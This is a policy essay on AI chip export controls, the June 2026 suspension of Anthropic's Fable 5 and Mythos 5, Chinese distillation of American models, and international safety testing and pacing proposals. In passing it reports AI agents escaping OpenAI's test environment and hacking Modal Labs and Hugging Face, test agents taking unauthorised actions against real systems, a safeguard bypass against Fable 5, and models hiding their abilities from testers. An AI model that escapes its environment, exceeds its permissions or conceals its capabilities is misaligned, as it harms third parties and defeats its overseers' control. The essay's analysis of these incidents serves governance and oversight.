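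The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The rule attaches a condition to the chips rather than treating all remote access as an export. Anyone, anywhere in the world, needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country.

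*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the condition still applies after the chips are sold, including when a data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer, and that linked sites count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The limit is tight but not a total ban, since 760 H100s could still train the example model in about eight months. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

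Another part of the rule does more damage to the goal of having many actors. It now also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, as long as someone files monthly reports. A university in São Paulo that wants its own cluster must therefore wait for a licence even if it has never had a Chinese user, while Amazon can fill a data centre in the same city without one. If the university rents from Amazon instead, Brazil has the same computing power but less control over it.

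The rule also threatens a large local industry. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. She estimates that the share could reach 63 percent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Some of these sites may close or be sold to American companies. If the Chinese tenants left and the local owners stayed, local developers might get cheaper computing for a while.

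Requiring cloud companies to check their customers would be a narrower measure. *Weekly*, a newsletter on chip policy, supports a proposal that these companies verify who is using their machines and tell the American government. Congress is considering a broader version, the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine exports to include remote access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that if BIS issued rules under the act, cloud companies would have to confirm that a customer either faces no restrictions or has a licence. Either approach would let the university in São Paulo buy its chips if BIS also dropped the licence requirement for Brazil.

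### Whether chip controls slow China

A rough rule converts computing power into time. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year,

delay in years = log₁₀(compute without the restriction ÷ compute with it).

A developer with a tenth of another's compute is a year behind it, while one that loses a fifth of its compute falls behind by five weeks. The table applies this to China.

| What China lacks or might lose | Ratio | Delay |
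|---|---|---|
| The American share of compute acquired since 2022 (72% against 10%) | 7.2 | 10 months |
| All the compute it rents abroad (23% of its total) | 1.3 | 6 weeks |
| The part it rents in South-East Asia | 1.2 | 4 weeks |
| 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong | 1.2 | 4 weeks |

The 23 percent is the Institute for Progress's estimate for 2026. Garcia Herrero cites it along with data showing that two-thirds of China's overseas rentals are in South-East Asia. The last row uses a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. On these figures, the new remote access rule would delay Chinese developers by a few weeks, and Beijing is imposing a similar delay by holding up imports.

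The rule of thumb underestimates China's delay if controls limit how fast its compute can grow, because the gap then widens every year. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output of AI compute could fall from just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. If China's total compute fell fourfold relative to the American total over the same period, the delay would grow by about seven months.

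Smuggling weakens restrictions on chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that smugglers brought in about $3 billion of chips. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, however, it doubts that smuggling can supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of its gap in computing power.

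Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese model in spring 2026, was at least five months behind the best American models, while the compute gap would suggest ten. American companies divide their compute among competing laboratories and use much of it to serve customers, which may explain some of the difference. Chinese developers may also have better methods or copy more. If America's best models are unreleased, the true lag is longer. The controls have probably delayed China by months, but nobody can separate their effect from everything else that changed after 2022.

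The controls have also helped China's chip industry by giving Huawei and Cambricon customers who had no alternative. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China, even though Garcia Herrero puts leading Huawei and Cambricon chips 55 to 75 percent below an H100 in performance. But Beijing is now rejecting better American chips that it could have, so it clearly wants a domestic industry regardless of the controls. Relaxing them might therefore not bring those customers back to Nvidia.

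A Chinese rival to Nvidia could help other countries by giving them a second supplier. It won't help them much soon, because Huawei makes so few chips and Chinese developers are short of them.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls can delay a competitor but can no longer determine who leads in AI. It cites two figures: Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. These figures are good evidence that chip controls did not keep Chinese AI from spreading, but weaker evidence about who leads, because the best American models aren't available for download.

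### Eighteen days in June

Chip controls work slowly, but a government can cut off access to a model in an evening, as the United States did in June 2026.

Anthropic had two new models, Fable 5 for the public and the more capable Mythos 5 for a smaller group. Some foreigners already had access to models of this kind. Britain's AI Security Institute had run hacking tests on an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. Fable was on sale worldwide.

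On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary way for AI companies and the government to cooperate on releasing frontier models. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Officials feared that users could access the model's full hacking abilities.

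On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, wherever they lived. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. As far as Anthropic could tell, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The technique had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,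 but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Anthropic was losing sales, so it had reason to play down the danger, but the government could check its claim about other models.

A second letter on 26 June allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not help Fable users, or foreign hospitals and power companies that wanted Mythos.

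Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return the next day. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the order as in force from 12 to 30 June, or 18 days, slightly longer than the two weeks Fortune reported.

#### Why lawyers called the order novel

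Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS's regulations also let it require a licence when a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

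The law firm found little precedent for using either of them this way:

- Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. Even the AI Diffusion Rule covered only weights. In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't name one.
- The letter treated use through an API as an export, which contradicted BIS's published advice that remote use of software is not one. If BIS already had this power, Congress would have less need for the Remote Access Security Act.
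- The rule on military intelligence covers particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner in the world, including Canadians and Britons.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The withdrawal made that case much less urgent but left the legal question unresolved. If the reasoning in the letter is sound, Commerce could send a similar letter to any American company that lets foreigners use its AI online.

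#### What the episode shows about dependence

The June order showed that a foreign customer can lose access to a model without warning, for reasons unrelated to the customer. Cloud contracts often promise 99.9 percent uptime, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. Eighteen days without service would use up about 49 years of that allowance.

The episode is much weaker evidence that Washington would cut off an ally to win a trade dispute, or deny a country access for a year. The order affected Americans too, and Commerce dropped it within three weeks. Customers could also switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor such as OpenAI, so the episode is a poor test of what would happen if every frontier provider stopped service at the same time. A long cut-off would also do more harm over time, as the remaining models fell further behind.

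The next order could affect only foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. If such controls let a company cut off foreigners alone, the government would face far less pressure at home to withdraw its order. Foreign governments should worry more about this than about a repeat of the June order.

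American officials can also limit access without issuing an order. On 26 June, at the government's request, another AI developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, and it told the government who the partners were. A country that wants early access this way needs its hospitals or its cyber-defence agency to be among the partners.

### Copying by distillation

Developers in a country without access to the best chips can still learn from models that other people trained on those chips. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The most useful answers show the reasoning step by step, because the weaker model can then learn how to solve similar problems.

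In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American AI models. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly hid their activity by using resellers and proxy services, shared premium subscriptions among teams, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them.

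The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the secrecy, the scale and the breach of American companies' terms of use. DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation in 2025, when Nature published DeepSeek's paper on the R1 model. DeepSeek said that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, although the web pages it used might have included some of their output. The agencies say that DeepSeek did use distillation to train R1.

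#### How much of the catch-up it explains

The agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy and say that it greatly shortens development, but nobody has published a convincing estimate of how far behind these companies would be without it.

Distillation seems to add to ordinary training but can't replace it. If a company collects five billion tokens, it has only one three-thousandth of the 15 trillion in the earlier training example, so the model must learn most of its language and facts elsewhere. But a small amount of good reasoning can improve a trained model a lot. At $25 per million tokens, five billion would cost $125,000, and training the 70-billion-parameter model on them would take about $3,000 of computing. Raising the price of API access therefore won't stop a company that can afford to train a large model.

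The compute rule predicts that China should be roughly ten months behind, but the public lag in spring 2026 was about five. Distillation might account for all of the five-month difference, but so might better engineering, published American research or the way American companies divide their chips. Distillation can't easily explain a Chinese model that overtakes the best American one, because there would be no better model to copy. One test is whether the lag grows after American companies make copying much harder, provided that chip supplies don't change much at the same time.

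#### What stopping it would cost

An AI company can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning, limiting how much one account can use, and checking who its customers are. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for outside researchers to check the model for safety problems. Identity checks inconvenience customers and may shut out some, such as a customer in Nairobi who lacks the right documents.

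Distillation is also one of the cheapest ways for a developer in Seoul or Paris to keep up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers in any country from using outputs to build competing models, so strict enforcement would protect the leading companies from allied developers as well as Chinese ones. American companies could reduce the effect on allied developers by selling them licences to distil, perhaps limited to models that are a few months old. The companies would earn money from distillation they can't fully prevent, and their customers could stop hiding it.

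### Choosing a restriction

A government that wants to limit what spreads without shutting out everyone else can work through five steps:

1. Name the harm and who would cause it.
2. Find the narrowest point at which it can stop them.
3. Estimate how much delay this would gain.
4. List who else would lose access.
5. Set a date on which the restriction ends unless new evidence supports it.

Officials easily skip the third step because restricting a powerful technology sounds useful even when the target can get the technology another way. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that export controls on AI work only at the right chokepoints. Estimating the delay is a good way to find out whether a chokepoint is the right one.

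#### Chips for a neutral country's public cluster

Suppose Marland stays neutral between the superpowers and applies to buy 11,000 American chips for its government data centre. Washington fears that the Chinese army or a Chinese AI company will get the chips, or the use of them. Refusing the sale would prevent this, but a licence might too, if it required inspectors to count the chips twice a year, listed the permitted users and limited Chinese customers.

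Even if all 11,000 chips went to China, they would add 0.4 percent to its 2.8 million H100-equivalents. By the compute rule, that would move Chinese developers ahead by about 15 hours. If each chip had the power of three H100s, the gain would be under two days.

A refusal would deprive Marland's army, tax office and hospitals of their machines. It could also push the country towards Chinese suppliers and give it a reason to withhold its vacuum pumps. Washington should approve the sale.

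The conditions are still worth having, because other countries besides Marland will apply. If fifty such countries each passed on 11,000 chips, China would gain about four weeks. Inspections that kept the losses to a tenth of the chips would reduce that gain to three days. The conditions could end after four years, when the chips will be far behind the best available.

#### A model with strong hacking abilities

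Suppose an American company has a model that can take over a poorly defended company network in half its attempts. Criminals or hostile states could use it before owners fix their vulnerable systems. Nationality is a poor way to identify these attackers. A ransomware gang can use a stolen American account, and a hospital in Marland runs much the same software as one in Ohio.

A narrower control would restrict only the model's hacking abilities. The company could let anyone use the model for ordinary work, but require a verified identity and a legitimate reason before the model helps someone find or exploit software flaws. The Amazon researchers showed that such safeguards can fail, so the company would also have to watch for misuse and close accounts quickly. If tests showed that users could easily get around the safeguards, the government would have a good case for holding back the whole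 model until the company fixed them.

How long restricting this model delays attackers depends on which other models they can get. Judging by 2026, they could download an equally good hacking model in six or seven months. If another company already sells one with weaker safeguards, the restriction achieves almost nothing, as Anthropic objected in June.

Defenders everywhere would lose access, so verified software makers, hospitals and cyber-defence agencies, including those abroad, should get it first. The June exemptions did this only for American organisations. An unfixed flaw in a foreign supplier's software can also let attackers into the American companies that use it.

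The restriction should last no more than six months, and end sooner if an equally capable open-weight model appears. If the government barred foreigners from using an American model for nine months and such an open model came out after six, attackers could use the open model freely for the last three months while foreign hospitals still couldn't use the American one to defend themselves.

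## Holding many developers to common safety standards

Withholding one American model that is good at hacking doesn't stop a developer in Seoul or Hangzhou from releasing an equally capable one. A world with many developers therefore needs safety rules that bind all of them. This takes five steps: agreeing on what to test, testing models before release, sharing reports of what goes wrong, checking that others comply, and responding to those who don't. Having more developers can make testing and incident reporting more useful, because they can share the work. It also makes it harder to check compliance and respond to violations, because each new country adds a government that may protect its own developer.

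### What twenty jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues give the most detailed account of what governments outside the United States and China have done. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of 19 countries and territories plus the EU. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, tests of models, bans and ways to detect breaches of them, and duties to report serious incidents. They accepted only official texts, asked outside experts to check their work on each jurisdiction, and recorded when a complete search found nothing.

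The study found 101 relevant documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions cover at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of the individual rules are in binding law.

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Rules on testing and verification | 136 |
| Those in binding law | 6 |
| Binding duties to test that apply to a model's developer | 2 (EU and South Korea) |
| Testing rules that mention self-assessment | 90 |
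| Testing rules that allow for an independent tester | 30 |
| Jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI | 11 |
| Jurisdictions whose body can act on what it finds | 1 (EU) |

The study's abstract lists only the EU as placing a binding duty on developers, but the detailed findings also include South Korea. The study covers what the texts require, and practice may be stricter. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers also based their criteria partly on EU law, which favors the EU in the comparison.

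### Agreeing on tests and running them

Safety testing is the method that governments' rules name most often, but most of the 21 rules that name it don't say what counts as passing. Only two rules, one in the EU and one in Britain, call for measuring how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. Four, in New South Wales and India, call for testing whether people can stop or override a system.

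Government testers cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten founding members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. Members have tested the same models together to find out where their methods give different results. Shared methods could save a lot of work if countries accepted each other's results. Twenty countries would then need only 20 sets of tests to cover the models of twenty developers, instead of the 400 they would run if each country tested every developer's models itself. So far no member has to accept another's results, and the network cannot stop a model's release.

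Most national AI safety institutes cannot require developers to submit models for testing. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal mandate and examines only the models that companies choose to submit. Testing also carries risks. In July 2026 the institute disclosed 19 events in ten test runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A country that sets up a new institute therefore needs secure facilities as well as good testers.

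The EU has the strongest rules. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it against simulated attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Developers can use a code of practice to help show that they comply, but the code binds only those who sign it. Even the EU does not require developers to have their models tested by an outside party.

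The compute threshold is a poor fit for newcomers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and the 70-billion-parameter example model both fall below it, and as methods improve, later developers will need less compute to match a model at the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but somebody has to notice the model first. A short capability test for every new general-purpose model would be a better filter.

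### Sharing incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the agents that escaped its test environment had hacked Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Every other developer could then check its own test environments for the same weakness.

Sharing reports of flaws is one area where having more developers can make everyone safer. Suppose a certain flaw appears at random at each developer, once every 20 months on average. A developer working alone would wait that long, on average, for its first warning, while ten developers who share reports would all be warned after an average of two months.

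Current rules would miss many such warnings. Schwab and colleagues found no rule on reporting serious incidents in eight of the twenty jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan. They also cite a comparison of Californian and EU law that found three gaps in both. Developers have no duty to report near misses, nobody adds up related incidents that are each too small to report, and there is no faster reporting process for harm that would be irreversible. Fewer than a quarter of the rules that require risk assessments also require the assessor to send the result to a named authority.

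Developers have good reasons not to report safety incidents, because a report can help a competitor or a plaintiff. American aviation has the same problem, and addresses it partly by having NASA, which cannot punish anyone, collect confidential reports from pilots. Most AI institutes also have no power to punish developers, which makes them weak regulators, but they could collect confidential reports well for the same reason.

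### Checking and responding

A developer can falsely claim to have run every test, so someone has to check. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, these evaluators will verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. This goes well beyond what most laws require, but a company that voluntarily admits evaluators can also remove them.

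The cloud companies are a natural place to check on other developers. A handful of them own most of the world's AI compute, so regulators could find most large training runs by asking those few firms. This is awkward for anyone who wants more independent actors, because if every country owned its data centres, countries would depend less on those companies but training runs would be harder to inspect.

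Having more developers also requires somewhat better policing, as in the earlier market model. That model assumes that a developer caught breaking the rules loses its income for the round, but few governments can impose a penalty close to that. South Korea's law caps its fines at 30 million won, about $21,000, which is negligible for a frontier company. Many bans also provide no way to detect a breach, including 27 of the 39 absolute bans that Schwab and colleagues mapped.

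### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has the widest membership but the least power over developers. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes hundreds of guides and sets of principles, but says that only a few states participate continuously in the most important international work. He concludes that governments still decide what gets negotiated and carried out, even though companies and charities join the discussions, and that the results are mostly non-binding.

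In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies to fill part of this gap. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence on non-military uses of AI each year, without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and others, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can test models, inspect companies or penalise anyone.

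The panel could still help countries agree on what to test, which is the first step, because it gives those without an institute the same evidence as those with one. A binding treaty would not necessarily do more. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, and Schwab and colleagues found that it contains no duties specific to general-purpose models.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

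Some employees of frontier companies think tests and reports won't be enough if AI starts to automate AI research. In an open letter published on 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (reprinted in full in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and 1,324 employees had signed it by 2 August (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

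The letter's signatories argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone. One of them, OpenAI's Geoff Penington, warned that a coordinated slowdown could raise antitrust problems, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter badly understated the danger. The letter probably attracted so many signatures because it asked only for preparation.

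OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

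#### Perplexity as the yardstick

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads N tokens and, before seeing each one, gives a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a level developers agree not to go below. Researchers call the logarithm of perplexity the pretraining loss.

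On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Such a limit would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. He also thinks the measure is easy to game and that developers could use the wait to find better ways to train.

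There is good evidence for his main objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still gained capability about half as fast as the open frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, a frontier that gains 1.1 points a month on the Epoch index would still gain about 0.6 under a limit.

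*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a developer could cheat such a limit. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability has infinite perplexity on any test text containing a Z, however capable it is. Auditors would spot this trick, but subtler ones might require them to read the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They would prefer to limit new training methods as well, because unused discoveries could leak or cause a sudden jump in capability when the limit ended.

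#### What pacing would mean for a developer behind the frontier

The July letter would place no burden on a developer in Seoul or Paris now, but it gives the main role to the US government. Developers outside the leading group would have to accept tools that others had designed, so their governments have a reason to join early.

A fixed capability limit would stop the leaders and let everyone else catch up. The best Chinese model of spring 2026 was five to seven months behind the leaders, so several more developers could draw level with them after a seven-month halt. That would give countries more alternatives if one supplier cut them off, but it would shrink the lead that lets a front-runner take precautions. Governments could reduce the danger of a sudden race by raising the limit in small steps.

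A perplexity limit would barely constrain a national developer that adapts somebody else's open weights, because that developer does no pretraining. It could keep improving the model through reinforcement learning, the activity that worries Kaplan, unless the limit covered reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest restricting the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. They would treat work that uses little compute as negligible, so the limit would exempt most small developers but might still apply to a large national project.

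### What middle powers could add

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals with about $10 million to award, argues that countries such as Britain, Switzerland and Singapore could serve as outside testers and neutral verifiers of agreements. It notes that Britain pioneered AI safety institutes and that Singapore brought American, Chinese and other researchers together to agree on safety research priorities.

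Neutral testing may be the most useful of these roles. American and Chinese companies would not hand their best models to a laboratory in the other country, but each might let Singaporean testers run an agreed set of tests on its premises and report only whether the model passed. The weights would stay with the company. The testers would need enough skill to notice a model that hid its abilities, which few countries have today. Both sides would also have to trust them not to leak what they learned.

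Verification methods can also come before an agreement. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international group of scientists began to work out how seismometers could detect underground nuclear tests. Governments did not agree on a complete test ban until 1996, but by then the methods existed. Middle powers could similarly develop ways to count chips or measure a model's capabilities without waiting for the United States and China to negotiate.

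Mediation is harder to count on. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, thinks global coordination could begin with just the United States and China. The two can talk without a host, and a country that has joined Pax Silica or the World AI Cooperation Organization may no longer look neutral. A mediator is more likely to help settle technical disputes under an agreement than to persuade either power to sign one.

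Supply chains give a few countries leverage. The Dutch government could in principle make exports of ASML's machines depend on safety rules for the data centres that use the resulting chips. But ASML sells to chip factories, several steps away from any AI developer, and the threat would invite American retaliation. The Netherlands might also want to use this leverage to secure access to frontier models, and it can't use it for both purposes.

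### Whether countries without frontier developers have any hold

Leicht thinks rules from middle powers do little to constrain frontier companies. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, enforcing it against American companies is politically fragile, and international agreements can't bind a US government determined to control its own AI industry. He would rather these countries govern how people use AI. Canada's experience supports his case. An expert there told the researchers that the country's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

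Developers have a reason to meet a country's safety standards because they want its customers. A developer would not leave a market that brings in $5 billion a year to avoid safety tests that cost $50 million, but it might leave one that brings in $20 million. Ten countries of that smaller size could together offer $200 million a year if they all accepted the same tests. Common standards therefore give small countries bargaining power that they lack alone.

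Companies could still comply through paperwork alone. One scholar whom Schwab and colleagues cite argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe. Another replies that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so adopting them worldwide is cheaper than building two versions. Each is probably right about some of the duties. Better protection for a model's weights helps everyone because the developer has only one set, whereas a developer can choose to send incident reports only to the EU.

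Controlling market access gives governments the least influence over a developer that publishes its weights for free and has few paying customers abroad. The developer's own government, or whoever supplies its compute, has much more.

### A new developer asks for public compute

Marland's small AI developer asks for 2,000 of the government's 11,000 chips for a year. That is 17.5 million chip-hours, worth $35 million at $2 each. It is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model, with some left over for experiments. The government could attach the conditions below. The costs are based on an engineer's salary of $150,000 a year.

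| Condition | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Name the tests and pass marks before training starts | $50,000 for two engineers over two months |
| Let an outside institute test the model before release | $175,000 for ten testers, and six weeks' delay |
| Protect the weights against theft | $750,000 for five security engineers, and slower research |
| Report incidents and near misses within three days | $150,000 for one engineer, and some embarrassment |
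| Receive the compute in four instalments, with a review before each | A week or so if a review runs late |
| Publish the weights only if they add no dangerous ability to existing open models | Perhaps months without customers who need their own copy |

The staff cost $1.1 million, about 3 percent of the value of the compute. The six-week delay matters less to a newcomer than to a leader. A developer two years behind the frontier would slip to about 25 months behind, while a front-runner with a two-month lead would lose more than two-thirds of it. Newcomers can therefore be careful without losing much ground, though Marland should exempt small projects, because a university team with $2,000 of computing time can't hire five security engineers.

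In the earlier example of four careful developers and a reckless fifth, the chance of a disaster was 33 percent. If the conditions made the fifth as careful as the others, the chance would fall to 5 percent. No one knows how far these conditions would lower the risk, but even a much smaller reduction would be worth $1.1 million.

Marland would have strong leverage over the developer until the weights left its data centre, so the contract should keep them there until testing ends. A developer with rich investors could refuse the deal and rent chips elsewhere. Marland could then require the same tests for any AI sold to its army, tax office and hospitals, and ask its neighbours to attach the same conditions to their own compute.

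A government that has spent $35 million on a national developer will be tempted to waive a safety test when the launch is running late, so it should also let another country's institute decide whether the model passes.
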